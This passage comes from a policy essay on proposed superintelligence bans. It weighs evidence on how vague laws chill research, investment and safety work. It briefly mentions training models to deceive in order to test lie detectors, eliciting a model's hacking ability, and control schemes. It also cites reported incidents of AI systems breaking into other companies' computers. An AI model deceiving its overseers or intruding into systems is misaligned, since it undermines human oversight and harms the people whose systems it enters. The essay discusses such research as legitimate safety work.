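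The recovery was quick partly because people found ways around the block. Searches in Italy increased for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and so did use of the anonymity software Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the programmers may have spent those two days setting up such tools. A two-day delay in publishing software is minor, and even the 50% figure is uncertain because it is based on a rare event over a short period.

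Italy's ChatGPT block is still useful evidence because its scope was clear, so whatever harm followed came from losing the tool rather than from uncertainty about the rules. A superintelligence ban that also covered current models would do more damage. Programmers in the spring of 2023 had used ChatGPT for a few months at most and could still work without it, unlike a company whose product now runs on a general-purpose model. The American bill also forbids possession, so getting around the block could be a crime.

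### California's AI laws and the bills of 2026

Supporters of AI regulation often answer warnings about investment by pointing out that companies have made such warnings before. Predictions about California's SB 1047 were never tested, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Opponents predicted that it would drive AI companies out of the state and discourage developers from releasing open models.

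SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a poor substitute for that test. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't stop them from building anything. Growth in AI investment under SB 53 would be weak evidence of how investors would respond to the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, let alone to a ban with prison sentences. A fall would be just as hard to interpret, because many other things affect AI investment. The law also applies to only a handful of companies, too few for the kind of comparison that Jia and colleagues made across thousands of deals.

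The GDPR results give some idea of what to expect from the September 2026 bills. European investors reacted weakly in the two years when GDPR was certain to take effect but not yet in force. S. 5493 is unlikely to become law, so a large fall in AI investment because of the bill alone would be surprising. Such a fall would also be hard to detect this early, since investors may have negotiated many of this autumn's deals before Sanders and Casar introduced the bills.

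The early reaction in Europe was weak, except that deals in consumer-facing companies, which were the most exposed to the new law, had already fallen significantly before enforcement began, according to INFORMS. If investors are taking the 2026 bills seriously, the first signs should appear among the start-ups with the most to lose, such as those building agents that carry out AI research. Rising total spending on AI could hide this completely, so a better test would compare funding for those start-ups before and after September with funding for AI companies whose products are far from having any of the listed precursor traits. If the bills began to look likely to pass, investors could react much faster than they did in Europe, because GDPR gave companies two years to prepare and the American pause would begin at once.

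## Evidence on academic research

University scientists can stop a project because a rule forbids it, because they fear punishment, or because they lose their grant. These causes usually occur together, so the effect of an unclear rule is hard to isolate. A superintelligence ban would forbid some research and threaten violators with prison. It would not cut research budgets directly, but the American bill's ban on funding covered systems could make cautious funders withdraw too.

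### Stem cells after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists obtain them by destroying embryos. Federal grants could pay for work on existing cell lines but not for creating or studying new ones. Researchers could still legally use private and state money for all of this work, and they did not risk prison for doing it.

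America's share of world science was shrinking anyway, so a simple count of papers would exaggerate the damage to embryonic stem cell research. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) therefore compared the field with RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both in 1998, and no new policy restricted RNAi. For each year up to 2007, the study counted how often American and foreign authors cited 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNAi.

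Suppose American and foreign teams start out publishing equal numbers of papers in both RNAi and stem cell research. A few years later, the Americans publish 80 RNAi papers for every 100 foreign ones, but only 40 stem cell papers for every 100. The RNAi figure suggests they would have published 80 in stem cells too, so they published half as many as expected.

By this measure, American stem cell research fell 51% short in 2001, 59% short in 2002 and 2003, and 29% short from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to detect statistically.

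The drop began surprisingly early. Research takes roughly six months to a year to reach print, so most papers published in 2001 were under way before Bush announced his policy. American laboratories hadn't lost federal grants for this work, because there had never been any. The Clinton administration had invited applications in 2000, and the Bush administration put them on hold. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty about the policy, rather than the policy itself, may have discouraged research. That is plausible, but the drop came so fast that something else may have started it. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were also expanding their own stem cell research, and a comparison with RNAi cannot correct for that.

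Rich universities coped better. The average shortfall was about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions, and the top group recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who took both federal and private money had to keep a separate laboratory for each. In The Scientist's article *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said this took so much time and money that "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

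Foreign partners helped as well. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, while purely American papers did worse. A superintelligence ban would leave researchers with fewer alternatives. Under the American bill, a private donor could not legally replace a federal grant for a covered system. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world," which could rule out foreign partners. Researchers whose work is lawful but close to the line could still look for a donor more willing to take risks, and those at Harvard would probably find one sooner than those at a small state university.

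The study also hints that the policy hurt research it did not restrict. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cell research with research on adult and animal stem cells, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. If American scientists had moved into the unrestricted work, this comparison should have shown a larger gap than the one with RNAi. The smaller gap suggests that American research on other stem cells fell behind too, perhaps because many laboratories used both kinds.

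*Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) reported instead that the American contribution stayed at an "unaltered high level" over the decade. Both findings can be true, because a country can remain a leading producer while producing less than it would have under another policy.

A second episode came closer to isolating the effect of uncertainty. President Obama lifted Bush's limits in 2009, but a federal judge suspended the funding in August 2010, as Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick describe in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*. An appeals court let it resume within weeks while the lawsuit continued. Of 370 stem cell scientists surveyed while the case was pending, 50 (roughly one in seven) were delaying plans for embryonic work, 34 were moving away from it and 44 said that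 uncertainty was impeding their research, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. The survey's report, *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011), also found effects on scientists who did not use embryonic cells. These effects occurred even though the scientists' grants were at risk, not their liberty.

### Gun violence and the Dickey Amendment

In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, from using injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". This provision, known as the Dickey Amendment, does not forbid research. But a study that finds guns in the home dangerous can look like an argument for gun control, and officials had to guess how Congress would see it. *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth*, by Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, reports that the amendment created uncertainty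 about what researchers could study and led to significant declines in funding. The paper's full title describes Congress as "prohibiting" federal research funding, which is broader than what Congress wrote.

Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, estimated how much research each of 30 leading causes of death would attract if research followed the death rate. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence received $22 million in federal research funding, 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion. Researchers published 1,738 papers on it, 4.5% of the predicted 38,897.

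These figures do not measure the effect of the amendment, because the data begin eight years after it passed and allow no before-and-after comparison. Research on falls received even less money relative to deaths, although the Dickey Amendment did not apply to it. The Trace (2017) reported that critics also attacked a comparison between gun violence and sepsis. Sepsis often kills people whose official cause of death is something else, so death statistics undercount it. The earlier work by Ladapo and colleagues has a better design, because it compares publications on firearms and young people with publications on other causes of death, before and after 1996. According to Stark and Shah, it found that firearm publications grew less than expected.

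It is harder to tell whether the amendment's wording or the loss of money did the damage. In 1996 Congress also cut $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had spent on firearm research the year before. President Obama requested an extra $10 million a year for CDC firearm research in every budget from 2014 to 2017, and Congress refused each time, according to Vice's *The gun lobby is suffocating firearm research*. In 2018 Congress confirmed in a report that the CDC may study the causes of gun violence, but provided no money to do so. The first dedicated funding, $25 million shared between the CDC and NIH, came in a budget passed in December 2019. New federal grants followed in 2020, although the amendment's wording remained in force.

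This sequence suggests that money was the main cause, as does the contrast between the two agencies. Congress later extended similar wording to NIH, but only the CDC had lost part of its budget over gun research. According to a 2016 article cited by Stark and Shah, NIH went on to fund gun research while the CDC avoided it.

Vague wording can still do harm. CDC officials could have paid for some gun studies out of general injury funds, but Congress had already taken money away, and any study near the line risked another cut. The unclear rule became much more frightening once people had seen what could happen to those who misjudged it. The ban's sponsors propose prison, so AI researchers would take the wording seriously even without a budget cut. The 2018 clarification may also show that guidance can come too late, since it took 22 years and many potential researchers had by then built careers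 on other subjects.

### Scientists of Chinese descent

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to counter Chinese threats to national security, especially the theft of technology. Over the same period, NIH asked universities to investigate hundreds of scientists, mostly for failing to disclose foreign support on grant applications. Working with Chinese colleagues remained legal, but scientists put themselves at risk if they described that work incorrectly on a form.

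*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States with records of where authors worked. According to Stanford SCCEI, a research center on China's economy, about 45% said they avoided applying for federal grants and 61% had considered leaving the country. Departures by China-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. An earlier version of the paper (2022) lists fear of liability for mistakes on forms among the reasons for avoiding grants.

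The survey did not use a random sample, and frightened scientists had more reason to respond. The migration figures don't have that problem, but departures were already rising before 2018, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 US life scientists who had published with partners in China with 78,086 who had published only with partners in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the first group published 2.1% fewer papers than expected, and citations to their work fell by about 10%. The decline started in 2019, before the pandemic. Some of the drop in citations may reflect other scientists' reluctance to cite the group rather than weaker research.

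Direct punishment explains little of the decline. By July 2021 universities and agencies had disclosed 214 cases of investigation, covering at most 0.6% of the first group. The decline was also no different at universities with publicly reported investigations. Jia, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, two of whom had lost NIH funding for several years. Others had not been investigated but no longer started projects with Chinese colleagues, because any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. They lost students and access to laboratories and equipment, and the first group as a whole did not compensate by working more with scientists in other countries.

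Fear also changed which funding scientists sought. Asian scientists in the first group lost about as many citations overall as their colleagues. For papers with NIH funding, however, citations fell by roughly 14% among Asian scientists and 8% among the others, which fits the survey's finding that many Asian scientists were avoiding federal grants. These scientists gave up money they could have applied for, whereas in the stem cell case the federal government withheld money from scientists who wanted it.

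*Pandora's Box* reported that in 2024 the NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had "unintended consequences" for Asian researchers. Of the cases considered here, this one best isolates the effect of threatened enforcement, and a ban with long prison sentences would create a similar threat. But the fear would probably spread differently, because scientists of Chinese descent cannot escape suspicion by changing topics, as computer scientists worried about a superintelligence law could.

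### Computer security research

Two US laws have worried researchers who look for security flaws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing computers "without authorization", a phrase it doesn't define. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. It has an exception for security testing, but researchers considered it too narrow to rely on.

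In 2000 the music industry invited the public to try to break its new digital watermarks. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded. In April 2001 an industry group warned them that publishing their results could expose them to legal action under the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and they withdrew their paper from a conference. They then sued for the right to publish. The industry said it had no intention of suing them, and they presented the paper that August. A judge dismissed their lawsuit, so no court decided whether publishing the paper was lawful.

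Four years later Felten and his student Alex Halderman found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG music CDs opened security holes in customers' computers. They spent several weeks consulting lawyers before publishing, while customers kept playing the discs, and another researcher announced the problem first.

No government withdrew a grant in either case, so the delays came from the laws' wording and the threat of enforcement, not from lost money. A superintelligence ban would create the same two problems. Two episodes can't show how much research the laws prevented, and both involved scientists at a wealthy university who eventually published. It is more worrying when a student without a lawyer finds a flaw and keeps quiet, but such cases leave no record. US authorities have since given good-faith security research some protection.

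### Would a ban reach AI safety research?

Safety researchers often study a dangerous ability by producing it in a model. To measure how well a model can hack, they use clever prompts or extra training to bring out its full ability. To test a lie detector for AI, they may first have to train a model to lie. A ban on precursors to superintelligence could therefore cover their work, even though they share the fears of the ban's sponsors.

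The table shows how the two 2026 texts would apply to five kinds of safety research. An exemption elsewhere in the American bill could change the entries in that bill's column.

| Research | US bill | UK draft |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating whether a scheme for controlling AI would fail | Outside | Outside |
| Examining how an open model works internally | Uncertain: depends on what else the model can do | Probably outside: studying a model need not improve it |
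| Training a small model to deceive, to test a lie detector | Covered if one trait is enough | Probably outside: the manipulation skill concerns seriously harmful acts |
| Training a model further to find the limits of its hacking ability | Covered: the hacking trait | Covered: "materially improve" |
| Running an agent that designs and carries out safety experiments unattended | Covered: "automate" | Covered: "material autonomy" |

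The provisions that clearly cover safety work are overbroad. The British draft would not accept a safety benefit as a defense, so a researcher who trained a model to hack in order to warn the public would be in the same legal position as one who did it to sell the model.

The chilling effect itself would fall on interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of open models. Many work at universities with small budgets and, like the retailer, could not test a downloaded model for every banned trait. They would also struggle to pay for a workaround, as the smaller universities in the stem cell study did.

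*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a forum post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to the book's proposed ban on publishing AI research, arguing that the line between safety research and research that makes AI more capable is thin. It quotes the book's co-author Nate Soares, who supported interpretability research in 2023 but doubted that all of it should stay in the open indefinitely, because understanding a model better may also help people build a stronger one. If Soares is right, some restriction of safety research would be deliberate, so not every lost safety project should be counted as an unintended effect of the ban. Researchers could still be unable to tell which projects the drafters wanted to stop.

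The American bill might also discourage people from learning skills that the new agency it creates would need. To confirm that a dangerous capability is gone from a system, the agency would need people who know how to elicit it. It could train its own staff, but today most people learn these methods at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, where the ban would apply. The 3 September summary mentions no exemption for research.

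Public reaction to the bill has mostly not addressed this question. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, warned that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and scientific progress. That objection concerns scientists who use AI as a tool and would apply even if the bill were perfectly clear. Two AI company employees explained why they endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as Cappelletti reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

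Neither statement, as reported, discusses the precursor list or how it would affect safety experiments. People who expect a catastrophe may think it is worth losing some experiments to stop the systems that made those experiments necessary.

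## The case for leaving the call undefined

Safety researchers, like others whose work a ban might affect, want to know what it would cover. Defenders of the *Statement on Superintelligence* reply that a one-sentence call was never meant to specify this. In their view, people have to agree on the aim first, and whoever drafts a law should work out the details.

### An aim before a plan

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in reply to Dean Ball soon after the launch. In thezvi's summary, Alexander defended vague statements of values, even without a method for carrying them out, because they create common knowledge that people care and specific plans can come later.

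An opinion can be widely held without being common knowledge. Suppose nine of the ten engineers in an office privately think the race to superintelligence is reckless, but each assumes the others are happy with it, so nobody speaks up. If all nine sign a public letter, their opinions stay the same, but each now knows that the others agree, and knows that they know it too. Raising the subject at a meeting no longer looks eccentric. The letter can do this even if the nine would disagree about the wording of a law. A detailed bill might have attracted only three of them, and the other six would still have seemed content with the race.

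Daniel Kokotajlo signed because the Statement seemed "basically common sense", and he said it was not a detailed policy proposal. He also remembered hearing people at OpenAI say they had to sell the public on human-level AI, or the public would get angry and stop them from building it. If the companies worry about this, visible opposition could matter before any law exists.

Earlier letters show that a specific demand can backfire. The March 2023 letter called for a specific pause, and thezvi complains that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone worried about future AI, including people who never wanted that pause. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It proposed no particular law, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run three of the leading laboratories,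 all signed it. The 2025 Statement falls between the two in detail, since it calls for a prohibition but sets no threshold.

Nate Soares would have written a different text but signed this one anyway. Another signer, a reader of thezvi's post, wanted the ban to cover human-level AI too, and a second reader replied that there probably wasn't enough consensus for that yet. Vagueness doesn't persuade everyone to sign, though. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* defends a later text aimed mostly at safety researchers outside the leading laboratories. That text was ambiguous between a ban and a pause, and some people who agreed with it still declined to sign.

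In Hardin's launch release, Stuart Russell defended the Statement by giving it a more definite meaning, as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That sounds like approving a new drug, and the Statement's first condition works similarly, since nobody may proceed until scientists are satisfied. But regulators can approve a safe drug that most people dislike, while the Statement's second condition requires public buy-in, which is missing from Russell's version.

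### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a theory of this kind of coalition in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He argued that people who disagree about fundamental principles can still settle practical questions by leaving the principles unresolved. For example, some people want to protect an endangered species for its own sake and others because it might be useful to humans. Both groups can support the same protection without deciding who is right, and neither has to feel defeated.

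The Statement fits this description in that its signatories could have different reasons for signing, such as national security for Admiral Mullen and human dignity for an evangelical pastor. But the signatories also left open what they were agreeing to. Sunstein recognized that situation too, noting that people may all favor racial equality while disagreeing sharply about affirmative action. Their agreement on equality puts off that argument, whereas two judges who agree on a verdict for different reasons have decided the case.

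Sunstein's theory is a better defense of the supporters' differing motives than of the call's lack of a definition. He usually advised people to agree on something concrete and leave the theory behind it unstated. For AI, that might mean a limit on training compute that a general, a pastor and a trade unionist could each support for their own reasons.

### Child labor and the ozone layer

Tegmark argued that people rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anybody had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor is far easier to define, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence itself. thezvi wasn't convinced that ease of definition was relevant. It isn't relevant to a public campaign, but it matters a great deal to whoever writes the law. The first federal child labor act, passed in 1916, defined the work it targeted by ages and hours: work by children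 under 14 in factories, by those under 16 in mines, and for more than eight hours a day by those aged 14 and 15. A factory owner could comply with the age limits by checking birth certificates.

In the debate Shapira hosted, Tegmark went further and said the law need not define superintelligence. It could list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require companies to show independent experts that their systems would not cause those harms. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system instead of a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he was copying how governments regulate other technologies.

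Not everyone who signed wants that system. In his introduction to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of the debate, the podcaster Nathan Labenz says he signed to help create common knowledge of opposition to a race. He is enthusiastic about AI doctors and dislikes the idea of a drug-style regulator for AI, though he might reluctantly accept one if nothing better were available. He concedes to Ball that turning the Statement into effective policy won't be easy.

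The ozone treaties are a better precedent than child labor, because governments wrote down a vague aim first and added limits later. By the early 1980s, many scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Negotiators could not agree on controls. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict aerosols, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed governments to "appropriate measures" against activities that "modify or are likely to modify the ozone layer", but did not limit any chemical.

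Two months later British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, named five CFCs and three related chemicals called halons. It froze consumption of the CFCs at its 1986 level and scheduled cuts of 20% and then 50%. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. Because the list was exact, governments could see which useful products it would affect, and they made exceptions for some, including asthma inhalers.

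This is roughly the sequence that Alexander had in mind, and it worked. But controlling CFCs had advantages that a superintelligence treaty would lack. Officials could count CFCs in tonnes, a small number of companies made most of them, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Agreeing on an aim first makes a later bargain possible without making it likely. The 1992 climate convention followed the same plan with much less success. It set out to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but the limits agreed at Kyoto five years later applied only to richer countries, and the United States never ratified them.

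### Would anyone sign the details?

Ball's main objection was that any workable version of the Statement "would not feel nice to sign". That objection can be tested against *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out in detail what the prohibition could look like in practice. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years.

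The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took four to five times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, outside a monitored facility, so a university department with three eight-chip servers in one room would have to move them or accept inspectors. The agreement would also ban some research into algorithms, although Scher and colleagues want those restrictions to be as narrow as possible.

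They openly acknowledge the drawbacks, which include giving up beneficial AI capabilities and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. People who signed the Statement because its preamble praised innovative tools might well hesitate over these. Ball's prediction looks right, at least for this version.

But people can support a just cause whose details are unpleasant. Ball granted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid £20 million to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved, and few abolitionists would have liked those terms. Alexander challenged Ball to explain why even an unattractive ban would be worse than doing nothing. *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line* makes the same complaint more sarcastically, saying that critics won't let people oppose superintelligence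 without a safe plan for stopping it but would let companies build it without a safe plan for doing so.

Ball prefers practical, incremental work. In the debate he described how standards usually develop in the United States: companies build a technology, people learn from using it, courts deal with the harm, and governments eventually write down what experience has taught. He expected this to take a decade or more for AI. Tegmark asked whether superintelligence might arrive before then, and Ball said "Maybe." Ball accepts that risk because he thinks a disaster is very unlikely, but anyone who thinks one mistake could be fatal would find it unacceptable. A clearer Statement would not have settled this disagreement.

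### Can a petition deter anyone?

A petition has no legal force, but it can make a law seem more likely. In the earlier example of an investor considering an AI project, waiting a year became the better choice once the chance of a ban on the project reached about 3%. Suppose a popular petition raises the chance of a law within the year from 2% to 4%. A start-up building autonomous research agents expects any such law to cover it, so its risk passes the 3% threshold and its investors wait. A medical software company that sees a one-in-ten chance of being covered carries on, because its risk rises only from 0.2% to 0.4%. The start-up might have carried on too if the petition had exactly described a target far beyond the start-up's agents.

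The real effect was probably much smaller. European investors reacted only weakly during the two years when they knew GDPR was coming, and in October 2025 there was no American bill to expect. Investors also had no date by which they would learn the answer, so they had much less reason to wait.

Expectations about regulation can also redirect investment. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when limits seemed likely again. The Statement's organizers would presumably welcome a similar shift in AI investment from superintelligence to controllable tools. But DuPont knew which chemicals might be limited. An investor reading the Statement can be confident that the ban wouldn't cover a protein-folding program, but much less confident about a general-purpose agent.

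The Statement could more plausibly deter beneficial work through reputation. On Penney's account of chilling effects, people unsure of the law follow what they take to be the accepted norm, and norms become accepted through common knowledge. If the Statement succeeds in making superintelligence disreputable, some students may avoid related subjects too. Its defenders can't easily claim that it changes how people see the race but doesn't affect anyone's choice of work. Still, a professor can correct this kind of misunderstanding in a conversation, without the court ruling that a misunderstanding about a criminal law may require.

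### What happened once somebody wrote a bill

Eleven months after the Statement, Sanders became what Axios called the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The defenders had predicted this sequence, in which a proposal would follow the general aim. How much the Statement contributed is unclear. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, never mentions it. The release cites the summer's incidents of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers, and promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous. As with the ozone hole, alarming news came between the general aim and the specific limits.

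S. 5493 supports Ball's prediction that a law would reach further than its supporters imagined, since it went beyond what at least one defender had expected. thezvi read the Statement as covering actions with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. The bill would pause advanced AI at once and ban systems with traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It would also make the prohibition permanent, whereas the Statement would lift it once both conditions were met.

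Support for the bill among organized groups and politicians looks narrower than it was for the Statement. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both backed the Statement, while the bill came from two progressives, one of whom chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon attended the same AI conference the week before, but that doesn't show that Bannon supports the bill.

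The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, though it does not oppose strict measures. Three weeks before the bill was introduced, the group's head, Brendan Steinhauser, called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping to end the AI race, Roll Call reports. Casar said that some critics, including people in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Both objections concern how to reach the goal, so a better definition of superintelligence would not answer them.

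Some AI company employees backed the bill, so its drafting did not put everyone off. Google DeepMind's Swante Scholz said that a ban on developing superintelligence "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future", though this endorses the bill's aim more than its clauses. Comparing support for the bill with support for the Statement is also a weak test of the effect of vagueness. Besides a definition, the bill added prison terms, a pause, a new department and two sponsors from one wing of American politics, and any of these could have put off people who signed the Statement.

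### What the polls asked

Ordinary voters don't divide so neatly by party. The 64% figure that the Future of Life Institute published with the Statement comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples, and read that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. The 64% combines the 30% who said nobody should ever develop such AI with those who wanted development only after confirmation that it could be safe and controlled. The Statement's conditional ban could appeal to both groups, but a law has to be either permanent or temporary.

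Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence overstates the same survey's findings. He counts everyone outside the 5% who backed the status quo as an opponent of a race, but Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as supporting continued development under current conditions and another 16% as ambiguous.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, shows how much voters' answers depend on the alternative offered. Common Dreams reported on a September poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, of more than 1,300 likely voters.

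| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | How companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once confirmed safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI before its developer can show that it stays under control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
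| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety and security standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently prohibiting superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

In the June survey, at least 61% of voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it, but did not choose a ban when they could choose standards instead. These answers are consistent, because the proposed ban covered everything more powerful than today's AI, which is far more than superintelligence, and people who share Russell's understanding of the Statement would choose standards too. Still, the result means that agreement with the aim is poor evidence of support for any particular law.

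The Data for Progress poll, in which 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats backed Sanders' proposal, measures support for another broad aim. The firm published it on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors introduced the full text, so voters could not yet have read the list of precursor traits. Common Dreams reports only the substance of the question, which concerned the pause and the prohibition.

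### From a call to a criminal law

All these arguments depend on somebody filling in the details later. Alexander wanted specific plans to follow, and Kokotajlo said that much work remained. Once legislators introduce a bill with 20-year sentences, those details are needed. A vague call may gather people who would never have agreed on a text, but leaving the offense vague does nothing more for that coalition and threatens many people who never joined it.

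At least one supporter has tried to extend the defense to the bill itself. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition with 271 signatures, concedes that the definition is contested and calls that a reason to bring in regulators now. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the points that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent.

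The first point is true, and the bill would create a department of experts. But the definitions that could send somebody to prison are in the bill, and a developer has to guess how the experts, and then a jury, will read them. The second point is a good reason to intervene before superintelligence exists. Legislators could do that by setting an earlier limit that developers can check before they start work, as the Montreal Protocol did by listing the eight chemicals manufacturers had to cut.

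## Whether slower AI progress in general counts as a cost

A limit that developers can check before they start would protect much of the lawful work that a vague ban might deter. Some supporters of a ban wouldn't see that as an improvement. They think AI in general is advancing dangerously fast, so they would welcome a ban on superintelligence that also discouraged a few start-ups and university laboratories.

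### Who wants a general slowdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers proposed the treaty with the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that it wants to persuade the most powerful governments to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also want to outlaw research into more efficient AI algorithms. *Why a research ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls such research "a lethal poison for humanity", because a good enough algorithm might let people train powerful AI on ordinary computers. They therefore intend the ban to stop professors from looking for training methods that need less computing power.

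In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI says it doesn't want to restrict narrow models such as those used in medical diagnosis. It would pause large general models that have more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training, or are likely to exceed GPT-4. Since GPT-4 dates from 2023, the last condition would now stop most work on new general-purpose models. *Pausing AI is progress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a pause would mean no new frontier models and argues that the time would go into research and better choices. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, described that bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

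Other supporters of a ban want useful AI to keep advancing. In a House of Lords debate in January, recorded in Hansard (2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath called for a moratorium on superintelligence and said he was "no Luddite". The Bishop of Hereford praised AI in diagnostics and drug discovery, then called an international moratorium "the only safe way forward". In The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Alex Sobel bases the case for his bill on the risk of losing control of superintelligence, not on the pace of AI in general. These supporters would see a medical project abandoned for fear of the ban as simply a loss.

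MIRI acknowledges AI's potential medical benefits. Its *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* recommends "Shut it down" even for a single international project with all other frontier development banned, but grants that a safer version isn't strictly impossible. A weak AI could extract the facts from medical papers, and developers could train a second system on those facts alone, stopping at the first sign of danger. MIRI thinks this might produce cures for cancer, but it also thinks hardly anyone is careful enough to try it.

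### What a year of delay costs and buys

The disagreement comes down to a comparison. A year's delay is worth having if

Δ*r* × *W* > *B*

where *B* is the benefit lost during the year, *W* is the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, and Δ*r* is how much the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

Suppose fear of a ban leads medical companies to shelve AI tools for a year, and the tools would have saved a million lives. An AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The delay would save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by just 0.0125 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9875%.

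Even if the tools would have saved ten million lives, a reduction in risk of an eighth of a percentage point would justify the delay. The example therefore depends on Δ*r*. If the leading laboratories also stopped for a year and the risk fell by a tenth of a percentage point, the delay would save eight million lives on average. If only the medical companies stopped, a million people would die and Δ*r* would be close to zero.

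People who welcome the wider slowdown tend to estimate Δ*r* for a halt to AI as a whole. Since a precise ban could also stop the leading laboratories, they should estimate only how much safety a vague ban adds by frightening everyone else.

### Jones on growth and extinction

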